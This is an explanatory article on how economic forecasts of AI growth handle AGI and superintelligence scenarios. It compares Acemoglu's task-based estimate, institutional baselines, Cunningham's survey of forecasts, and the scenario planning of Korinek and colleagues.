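# How economic forecasts of AI growth treat superintelligence scenarios

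## What a growth forecast measures and what a superintelligence scenario assumes

Economic forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much it will add to the output of a country or the world over the coming years. Banks, international organisations, academic economists and AI companies have published many such forecasts since 2023. In the lowest well-known estimate, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year, while in the highest, the world economy grows by 30 percent a year.

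Much of the gap depends on superintelligence, which means AI that outperforms people at all tasks or, for some authors, at all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a weaker idea, meaning AI that can do essentially any task a person can, at about human level. Some economists leave futures with such AI out of their forecasts. Others present them as a separate scenario, weight them by their probability, or treat them as the outcome to expect. To compare the resulting numbers, it helps to know what each one measures and what kind of AI its author assumed.

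### Output, productivity and compounding

Most forecasts concern real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. Others concern labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour, or total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. TFP is the usual measure of technical progress.

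A gain in TFP normally brings a larger gain in GDP, because a more productive economy also attracts investment, and the extra machines add output. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, TFP grows by 7.3 percent in the year to January 2030 and GDP by 15.4 percent.

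Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If growth rises from 2 to 3 percent a year, it rises by one percentage point, or 50 percent. Total gains are also easy to confuse with annual rates. In 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent over ten years. That is 0.68 percent a year, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), so reading the 7 percent as an annual figure overstates it about tenfold.

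Annual growth compounds because each year's rate applies to the previous year's output. At a constant annual growth rate *g*, output doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 | 190 |

The 2 percent row roughly matches the United States, where income per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century. The 30 percent row is the threshold that *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) set for "explosive growth" of gross world product.

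A headline figure such as "growth reaches 18 percent" also leaves out the path to that rate, which affects how large the economy becomes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes a scenario in which growth rises in a straight line from 2.07 percent in 2026 to 18 percent in 2045. The economy ends at roughly seven times its starting size, compared with 27 times if it had grown by 18 percent in all 20 years.

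### Medians, means and conditions

A forecaster who is unsure about growth has a distribution of possible rates but usually reports only one number. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The tail consists of the improbable outcomes at the far end of the distribution, and a tail of very high growth rates can raise the mean without changing the median.

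An unconditional forecast takes every possible future into account, including those the forecaster thinks unlikely. A conditional forecast describes what would happen if a stated scenario came true, without estimating how likely that scenario is. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), a survey led by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked the same people for both kinds. The median economist forecast American growth of 2.5 percent a year for the late 2040s unconditionally, and 3.5 percent if AI progress by 2030 turned out to be "rapid".

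According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, one more percentage point of annual growth would mean a GDP of $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion.

An economic model's results are also conditional, whatever they are called, because they hold only if the model's inputs are correct.

### The task model

Nearly all the economists in this debate use some version of the task model, which treats the economy as a very large collection of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* illustrates the model with a nurse's day. AI may come to chart patients' vital signs and order the ward's supplies by itself, and it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe a patient. New tasks may also appear, such as checking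 how well an AI sorts incoming patients.

The direct gain to the economy depends on how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for them, and how much it raises productivity on each. In the mildest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI could affect a fifth of all tasks by 2030 and people use it in a fifth of those cases, so AI is used for 4 percent of tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI could affect half of all tasks and people use it in 60 percent of those cases, so AI is used for 30 percent of tasks, and productivity on them more than doubles.

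How much the rest of the economy gains from this depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. When it is above 1, the economy can shift towards whatever has become cheap, but when it is below 1, the scarce tasks limit total output. For example, a hospital with instant paperwork but too few bedside nurses cannot treat many more patients. Economists use the term "bottleneck tasks" for tasks that AI does not do but that total output still needs. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, while noting that published estimates lie on both sides of 1.

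### What the "extreme" scenarios assume

The best-known scenarios of very advanced AI have similar names and quite different contents.

In the "rapid" scenario of Karger and colleagues, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 ("many" in the paper's abstract). Autonomous researchers do years of work in months or days, models write books of prize-winning quality, and robots can assist in any home or factory. A capability counts as achieved only if AI matches people on cost and reliability.

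The scenario specifies what AI can do but not how widely people use it. The survey team told respondents that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay deployment, so an economist could accept the scenario and still forecast ordinary growth. Respondents also had to judge which of three scenarios would best match the world, the most advanced of which was "rapid". A world with full superintelligence would therefore fall into the same category as one that only loosely fits the "rapid" description.

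The "extreme" scenario of Korinek and colleagues has a narrower scope and a much larger effect. It covers cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers, and leaves out rapid advances in robotics. In the scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and does nine tenths of that without a human worker. Anthropic describes this AI as more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks. Growth reaches 15.4 percent even though 70 percent of the economy's tasks are still done without AI, largely because the scenario assumes rapid adoption as well as the capability.

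*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models an "Agent World" in which autonomous AI can replace any worker, including researchers. Each agent does the work of between one and ten people, where ten represents an agent working around the clock at about twice human speed. The agents need computing hardware, and in some simulations there are fewer than one for every ten human workers, so AI that can replace any worker may still replace few of them. Sytsma also assumes that developers have worked out how to make such systems safe and that the economy adjusts without friction, and therefore presents the results as an upper bound on the gains.

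*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) assumes the broadest automation. Machines become able to do every task that people do, after 20 years in the "baseline" scenario and after five in the "aggressive" one. They never do any task better than people, because the model gives capital and labour equal productivity on each task that machines can perform. Growth comes from the economy's ability to keep building machines when it cannot produce more workers. This is AGI by the definition above, but it falls short of superintelligence.

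| Scenario | What AI can do | Physical work | How much people use it | Growth figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rapid" (Karger and colleagues) | Surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | Included | Each forecaster decides | 3.5% a year in 2045–2049 (economists' median) |
| "Extreme" (Korinek and colleagues) | Could affect half of all tasks by 2030 | Excluded | 60% of the cases where it could help | 15.4% in the year to January 2030 |
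| "Agent World" (Sytsma) | Replaces any worker | Included | As far as computing hardware allows | 5.8% a year over 2025–2045 (mean of simulations) |
| "Baseline AGI" (Korinek and Suh) | Every task, at human level, within 20 years | Included | Wherever machines are cheaper | About 18% a year |

None of these scenarios assumes both that AI is better than people at everything and that it is in general use. Sytsma's scenario with more productive agents comes closest, but only in the simulations where hardware is plentiful. The figures in the last column also cover different periods: a five-year average two decades ahead, a single year, a 20-year average, and the rate that growth reaches as automation nears completion. An economist could therefore believe both the 3.5 and 15.4 percent figures, expecting AI to be as capable as the survey describes but firms to adopt it far more slowly than in the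 Anthropic Institute's scenario.

### The spread of published forecasts

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest is by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the highest comes from GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI. Those in between include forecasts from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Goldman Sachs, and a joint essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek.

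| Forecast | Figure in the collection, per year | What it measures | Place and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | +0.07 | TFP | United States, ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | +0.15 | Productivity and GDP | United States, to 2035 |
| IMF (2025) | +0.2 | Productivity | Europe, five years |
| OECD (2024) | +0.25 to +0.6 | TFP | United States, ten years |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | +1.5 | Labour productivity | United States, ten years after wide adoption |
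| Baily and co-authors (2023) | +2.8 | Productivity, in their fastest projection | United States, first ten years |
| Korinek and Suh | +18 | Growth of output | A stylised economy, full automation in 20 years |
| GATE, Epoch AI (2025) | +30 | Growth of gross world product | World, by 2035 |

Cunningham labels the column of figures "annual excess growth", meaning the growth that AI adds. The two largest entries are instead total growth rates, so each includes a few percentage points that would have happened without AI, though this hardly matters at 30 percent.

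The choice of measure matters more for the forecasts at the bottom of the table. The OECD forecasts 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth, which its economists also express as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Acemoglu's estimate is 0.07 points for TFP, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* converts to about 0.12 points for GDP.

The 14 forecasts are also not independent of one another. The IMF's economists adapted Acemoglu's formula to Europe, and a study for the European Central Bank used it too. The Bank for International Settlements assumed 1.5 points of extra productivity growth, citing both Goldman Sachs and Baily and co-authors, and calculated the effect on GDP. The similar numbers in the lower half are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each institution had worked independently. At the top, it is doubtful whether "forecast" is the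 right word. Ege Erdil, lead author of the GATE paper, has said that 30 percent is an output of the model under some reasonable inputs, not a personal prediction for the next ten years.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) applies published growth rates to American GDP, including rates calculated for the world or for groups of countries, and finds a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Even at 30 percent growth a year, a $30 trillion economy would produce about $414 trillion in its tenth year, so the quadrillion makes sense only as a sum over several years.

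AI company leaders and investors have given their own growth figures, mostly without publishing a model. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 30 percent or more from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay "Situational Awareness".

Two important studies have appeared since Cunningham's list. The March 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues reports total growth, so its unconditional forecast of 2.5 percent is not directly comparable with estimates of AI's contribution. It is half a percentage point above the 2.0 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues reproduced much of the range using a single country, date and measure. In their scenarios, American GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent higher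 than it would be without AI. The smallest figure is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, the middle one matches what banks and consultancies were forecasting in 2023, and the largest is well above both. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

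## The case for forecasting from present evidence and leaving superintelligence out

Economists who leave superintelligence out of their forecasts argue that a ten-year forecast should rest on measured effects, and nobody has measured the effect of AI that outperforms people at everything. They rarely claim that superintelligence is impossible.

Past growth rates support these forecasters' caution. American GDP has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1947 and productivity by about 2 percent, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Computers and the internet arrived in those decades but brought only one short burst of faster productivity growth. Output per hour rose by roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, then slowed again, according to *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026).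 Frey expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did. Some countries, such as China, have sustained growth near 10 percent, but largely by adopting methods that richer countries already used, and no new technology has produced such growth in a country that was already rich.

This record is weaker evidence about AI that could replace people in general, because electricity and computers still needed workers to use them.

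Budget forecasters also have a practical reason to leave superintelligence out. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, measures every bill against a single baseline and aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Suppose its economists saw a 5 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth and otherwise expected 2 percent. The probability-weighted average of those two futures is an economy more than 1.8 times its present size after ten years, compared with 1.2 times at 2 percent growth. A Congress that budgeted for the average would be counting on tax revenue that had a 95 percent chance of not arriving. An office can accept this argument and still publish an extreme path next to its baseline, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas did in a 2025 chart.

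### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known forecast from present evidence is by Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on individual tasks to the productivity of the whole economy:

TFP gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy become 10 percent cheaper, total factor productivity rises by 0.5 percent. Acemoglu therefore needed estimates of how many tasks AI will affect within ten years and how much it will save on each.

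To estimate the number of tasks, Acemoglu started from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 judge which of 19,265 work tasks AI could affect. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. Weighted by wages, the exposed tasks make up 20 percent of the economy.

Firms will not automate a task if the AI costs more than it saves. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that 23 percent of the tasks exposed to computer vision (AI that interprets images) could be automated profitably within ten years. Acemoglu applied that share to all exposed tasks, including those that involve language, because no other estimate was available. He acknowledges this is a substantial assumption.

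Acemoglu based his estimate of the cost saving from AI on two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that people with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved queries about 14 percent faster. Acemoglu treated the average, 27 percent, as the saving in labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the tasks exposed to AI, so the saving in total costs is smaller.

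| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy affected | 0.20 × 0.23 | 4.6% |
| Saving in total costs | 0.27 × 0.535 | 14.4% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.046 × 0.144 | 0.66% |

The gain adds about 0.064 percentage points to annual TFP growth. Acemoglu considers even this an upper bound, partly because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with clear instructions and easily checked results. AI has less to learn from in tasks such as diagnosing a patient or advising a client. Acemoglu classifies about 27 percent of the exposed work as hard to learn and assumes a labour saving of only 7 percent on it, which reduces the ten-year TFP gain to 0.53 percent. He calls these assumptions speculative.

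If investment raises the capital stock in proportion to TFP, GDP rises by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years. A stronger investment response raises the upper figure to about 1.56 percent.

The April 2024 draft gave a slightly higher TFP gain of no more than 0.71 percent, according to its abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). A labour share of 57 percent instead of 53.5 would account for the whole difference. Journalists still often quote 0.55 percent, the draft's estimate after allowing for hard tasks.

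Other economists have put very different inputs into the same formula. Philippe Aghion, also a Nobel laureate, and Simon Bunel obtained a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from a research centre that Acemoglu co-directs, compares their inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed | 20% | 60% |
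| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No single difference is enormous, but they multiply. Both papers take their exposure figures from Eloundou and colleagues, so their different readings of the same study account for a factor of three. Measured effects therefore constrain a forecast less than they seem to, even when the forecast leaves out superintelligence.

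### What Acemoglu has said since

Acemoglu has kept the forecast but stated more clearly what it depends on. In a December 2024 column in Mint, *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda*, he noted that AI researchers have predicted human-level machines for decades. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, said in 1970 that they were three to eight years away. Acemoglu also concedes that breakthroughs may come sooner than expected.

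In a June 2026 interview with Fortune, published as *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu still expected AI to profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term. He argued that very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near. His 5 percent estimate is therefore conditional on AGI not arriving, and it can't be used to forecast growth if AGI does arrive.

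Acemoglu returned to the estimate in an essay for The Humanist Review's *People & Technology* (2026), the first issue of a magazine from Microsoft's AI division. Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon* quotes him calling the 5 percent "no more than a guesstimate". According to Inc. Russia, he acknowledges in the essay that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected. He argues that the forecast still broadly holds because few applications are both easy for firms to adopt and able to change how they produce. In October, Infobae's *Daron Acemoglu, economista turco y premio nobel, sobre la productividad* (2026) quoted him as saying that people had hugely exaggerated the benefits of automation.

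Acemoglu nevertheless regards AGI as a serious matter for policy. His article *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d'intelligence artificielle générale* (Acemoglu, August 2026) explains why he joined thousands of economists and AI researchers in signing "We Must Act Now", a call to policymakers and technology leaders. The article argues that replacing human labour with AGI would have unprecedented consequences. He can consistently worry about AGI and leave it out of a ten-year forecast, but readers who see only the 0.66 percent figure will not learn of his concern from it.

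### Institutional forecasts

The OECD's economists combine estimates of how exposed each industry is to AI with a model of how industries affect one another. According to Karger and colleagues, the OECD's 2024 paper, the source of the forecast of 0.25 to 0.6 points, warns that industries with little AI could hold back the total. A 2025 OECD paper estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the most exposed countries. The upper figure is large for an official forecast and would raise output per worker by about 14 percent in a decade. Neither paper's estimates include AI that speeds up research or a scenario close to AGI.

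*Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026), an article in the Richmond Fed's magazine, reports the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate that AI will have raised productivity and output by a total of 1.5 percent by 2035, just under 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. On this estimate, AI's contribution to annual growth falls from about 0.15 percentage points in the first decade to less than 0.04 by the end. The contribution would shrink like this if firms gradually adopted a fixed set of tools and then ran out of new uses for them. The pattern would be different if AI kept improving or made scientists more productive.

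The CBO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publish baselines for the whole economy, in which AI is one influence among many. According to Karger and colleagues, the typical baseline is 2.0 percent annual growth over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run. A single path this close to the recent trend may include a modest gain from AI, but it includes no visible allowance for an extreme case.

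Forecasts based on present evidence do change as evidence arrives. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of American economists, the median forecast of productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3 percent in 2023 to 1.8 percent in early 2026 (Kishor 2026, *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*). Over a decade, the extra half percentage point would raise output per hour by about 5 percent, more than four times the GDP gain that Acemoglu derives from AI. Some of the increase may have nothing to do with AI. Even so, this method has already required a large revision within three years, and it will always lag behind a technology that improves quickly.

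### The one-time shock objection

In his survey of growth forecasts, Cunningham objects that calculations like Acemoglu's treat AI as a one-time shock. They estimate the gain from using a given set of abilities and spread it over ten years, after which AI adds nothing more to growth. They also assume almost no progress beyond the AI that economists could observe when they wrote. On this reading, Acemoglu estimated the value of the AI of about 2023 once firms have adopted it, which is narrower than estimating how much AI will add to growth by 2034.

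*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticizes Acemoglu for presenting his main estimate as a limit on AI's whole effect when it covers only two of the four ways he says AI could raise productivity. The estimate includes automating more tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep, but it leaves out improving tasks that machines already do and creating new tasks.

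The paper does allow for some progress. The exposure figure includes tasks that AI could do only after someone built more software around language models. Acemoglu also tried a case in which the cost of computer vision falls by 10 percent a year, which raises the share of exposed tasks worth automating from 23 to 30 percent and the ten-year TFP gain to about 0.9 percent. These adjustments assume that existing abilities become cheaper and easier to use, but they add few new ones. The estimate of labour savings still comes from experiments published in 2023, one of which used ChatGPT-3.5.

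The paper mentions AI's effect on science but sets it aside because large scientific advances from AI seemed unlikely within ten years. That judgement looks less reliable now. In September 2026 the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argued in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities was already happening, and pointed to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. A mathematical proof adds almost nothing to GDP by itself, so Acemoglu may still be right about the economy, but forecasters can no longer assume that AI will contribute little to research before 2034.

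Acemoglu's formula would produce moderate growth even with the most generous inputs. If AI did all the labour in the economy for nothing, TFP would rise by 57.6 percent, which is labour's share of income in Acemoglu's data. With the investment response included, GDP would roughly double in ten years, or grow about 7 percent a year. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, an approximation for small changes, and Acemoglu does not apply it to anything so large. Because no inputs could make the formula produce growth of 30 percent a year, it is not evidence against explosive growth.

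Cunningham argues that economists disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found evidence against this in their survey, where most of the spread in long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about the pace of AI progress. Cunningham's point may still hold for published models, which each fix the abilities of AI in advance.

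### Expecting AGI and ordinary growth

Given that finding, another of Cunningham's arguments matters more, because it concerns people who do expect very capable AI. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks AGI is close but expects it to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects growth to stay at its usual rate of about 2 percent with AGI.

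Cunningham replies that an extra half a percentage point of growth a year for 20 years leaves output about 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. When a machine takes over a task at almost no cost, the economy saves nearly everything it used to spend on that task. A gain of 10 percent therefore implies that AGI automates only about a tenth of production, which is hard to reconcile with a technology that can do essentially any task a person can.

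The argument depends on AGI being very cheap. With Acemoglu's saving of 14.4 percent per task, a 10 percent gain would require AI to affect about 69 percent of the economy, so someone could expect AI to be nearly everywhere and still forecast half a point. But that saving comes from early chatbots that helped people work faster, and AI that replaced the worker entirely should usually save more. Investment also strengthens Cunningham's case, because in Acemoglu's conversion from TFP to GDP, a 10 percent gain in GDP needs a TFP gain of only 5.7 percent. Nearly free AGI could produce that gain by automating less than a tenth of production.

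A better defence of Cowen and Karpathy is that firms adopt new technology slowly. If AGI could do half of all production but firms used it for only a fifth of that half after 20 years, the gain would again be about 10 percent. The Tribune's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* reports Acemoglu's comparison with electricity, which only about half of factories and homes used by the 1920s, although New York and London had power stations by 1881. Acemoglu thinks AI could spread even more slowly, because firms must reassign work between people and machines and retrain their staff.

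Early surveys of firms fit this account. In one that Wells describes, economists from eight institutions questioned nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Just under 70 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity. Most of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed also expected ordinary growth. Their reasons included adoption lags, an ageing population and possible infrastructure shortages. On average, they still gave a 61.4 percent probability to "moderate" or "rapid" AI progress by 2030.

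Slow adoption delays gains without removing them. Brynjolfsson argues that for every dollar firms spend on equipment and software, they spend nine or ten on training and reorganisation. Little of that spending counts as output, so measured productivity can fall before it rises, which Brynjolfsson calls the productivity J-curve. Acemoglu cites the same pattern as a reason the estimate for the next ten years may be too high. Early data may overstate the gains of the first decade and understate those of the second. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason for a low ten-year forecast, but a weaker reason for a low forecast over Cowen's 20 years, because adoption could be accelerating by then.

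Electricity may also be a poor guide to AGI. People had to redesign each factory around electric motors, whereas AGI could, by definition, do much of the planning, programming and training that adoption requires. Buildings, machinery, regulation and customers' habits would still take time to change. The two sides differ mainly on how much of the lag comes from work that AI could do itself. Today's surveys cannot settle this, because the firms in them are adopting much weaker systems.

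Moll and Imas argue that adoption will be slow, even though they expect very rapid progress in AI itself. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4 to 5 percent as a much more reasonable baseline. That is at least double the 2.0 percent in typical official forecasts, so if they are right, those forecasts are far too low.

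## The case for showing extreme scenarios separately, without probabilities

Moll and Imas call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. Other economists doubt that anyone knows enough to say even that. They prefer scenario planning, which means calculating what would happen in each of several futures and publishing the results side by side. They argue that when nobody can defend the probabilities of these futures, it is more honest to report how much output would rise at each level of AI capability than to report an average across them.

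An average can also mislead a government that plans around it, as the CBO baseline example showed, because it may match none of the scenarios it averages.

### Korinek's argument

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, made the fullest case for the method in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), an article for the IMF's magazine. It begins with a disagreement about whether there is a limit to how complex a task the human brain can perform. One view is that there is no limit, so people will keep moving to more complex work when machines take over simpler work, as people have since the Industrial Revolution. The other is that the brain is a computing device with finite capacity, so AI that keeps improving will eventually match it on every task. Economic data so far cannot settle the disagreement, because a limit on the brain would make no difference until machines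 came close to it.

Korinek therefore recommends that governments plan the way investors manage a portfolio, by preparing for three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five. They should stress-test taxes, social insurance and financial regulation against each scenario and fix whatever would fail. They could also introduce small programmes that are easy to expand, such as a modest basic income. They should track AI benchmarks, investment, adoption and labour-market statistics to see which scenario is happening.

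In the same article, Korinek still estimated that each of the three scenarios had a greater than 10 percent chance, and he wanted expert teams to keep revising the odds. If the three scenarios covered every possibility, the chance of each would be between 10 and 80 percent. That range is too wide for a useful average, but it is enough to decide some questions. Suppose keeping an emergency income scheme ready costs 0.1 percent of GDP a year, and the scheme would prevent losses of 2 percent of GDP a year if AGI arrived. The scheme is worth having if the chance of AGI is above 5 percent, so a lower bound of 10 percent justifies it.

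Official bodies have taken up the method. In June 2025, Korinek (2025) asked the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, what its members' organisations should do now if they knew that AGI would arrive within one to five years. The question lets people who disagree about the odds work on the same problem. That December, the IMF held a scenario-planning exercise with Korinek's research initiative. The IMF's note on the exercise, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*, calls for treating AI as a transition that matters for whole economies rather than as a standard technology shock.

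### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

The September 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues is the most detailed use of the method so far, and this time they gave no probabilities. They wanted to express the whole range of published views in one model, so that economists who disagree could see which assumption divides them. Five inputs define most of each scenario.

| Input at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
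|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Two more inputs are how hard it is for office workers to find jobs in other occupations and how quickly those occupations advertise new jobs.

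The first three inputs determine the TFP gain, through nearly the same formula that Acemoglu used:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × tasks affected × use × gain per task

The formula uses the gain per task in natural logarithms, so a 57 percent gain becomes ln(1.57) = 0.45. For the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. It gives 0.7 percent for the modest scenario and about 14 percent for the extreme one. The largest result is 20 times the smallest, although none of the three inputs differs by more than a factor of three across the scenarios.

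Firms also have to buy the computing equipment that takes over people's tasks, and in the extreme scenario this extra capital adds more to GDP than the gain in TFP does.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
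| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Growth in the substantial scenario is already faster than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, when the American economy grew by 4.7 percent.

The last two rows of the table show why supporters of separate scenarios object to averaging them. In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger than it would be without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher. A government that relied on payroll taxes would collect almost no extra revenue while nearly 12 percent of the workforce was unemployed. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping office and professional workers' income at its no-AI level would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare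 combined. In the modest scenario, existing programmes could probably cope. A finance ministry can test its budget against each scenario without knowing the odds, and would learn little from testing it against an average of the two.

### Telling the scenarios apart

The authors hope that data will eventually show how likely each scenario is. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models at work suggest that AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks. The authors judge from Census Bureau surveys of firms that people use AI for those tasks about 10 percent of the time, so AI is involved in about 1.4 percent of all work.

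From there the scenarios follow S-shaped adoption curves with different slopes. By mid-2027, AI's share of all work is about 1.9 percent in the modest scenario, 2.8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4.5 percent in the extreme scenario. A year later the shares are about 2.6, 5.3 and 12 percent.

Korinek and colleagues think it may become clearer within a year or two which path the economy is on. The extreme path should stand out by mid-2028, if it is the right one. The modest and substantial paths will be harder to tell apart, because the starting point is uncertain. In late 2025 the Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when it weighted firms by number of employees. Korinek and colleagues had to guess how much lower the share was for individual tasks. An error of a few percentage points in that guess would hide the difference between those two paths in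 2027.

### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also compared their scenarios with public opinion. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for them. It asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI at work, how much time it saves, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

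Respondents disagreed widely. Fifty-two percent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees. Thirty-nine percent expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, and 40 percent said it never would. About 30 percent thought AI saves no time even on a task that suits it, and 49 percent thought it cuts the time at least in half.

Using each person's answers as model inputs gave a median result of GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path in 2030 and growth of 5.3 percent a year, very close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ran from 3 to 10 percent growth, so about a quarter of these people gave answers that imply growth of 10 percent or more. The growth figures come from 3,259 people, because Morning Consult asked a random part of the sample about 2027 instead of 2030, and the calculation required a full set of answers from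 each person.

Nobody in the survey forecast GDP, and the close match depends partly on how the authors converted the answers. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the authors read as 71 percent of knowledge work. But when knowledge workers were asked about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27 percent of their hours. That implies AI will affect only about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario. The survey is therefore weak support for treating the substantial scenario as the most likely one.

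### What the scenarios leave out

Besides robotics, whose absence is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030, the authors leave out catastrophic risks, political conflict, recessions and financial crises.

The paper is deliberately cautious about research. In its model, research takes the same share of GDP with AI as without it, so a larger economy spends more on research, but new ideas accumulate slowly. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Better ideas do not improve the AI, so any speedup AI systems bring to their own development appears only in the gain per task, which is set in advance. The model cannot produce the economic singularities found in some other growth models, and the paper treats its estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a lower bound.

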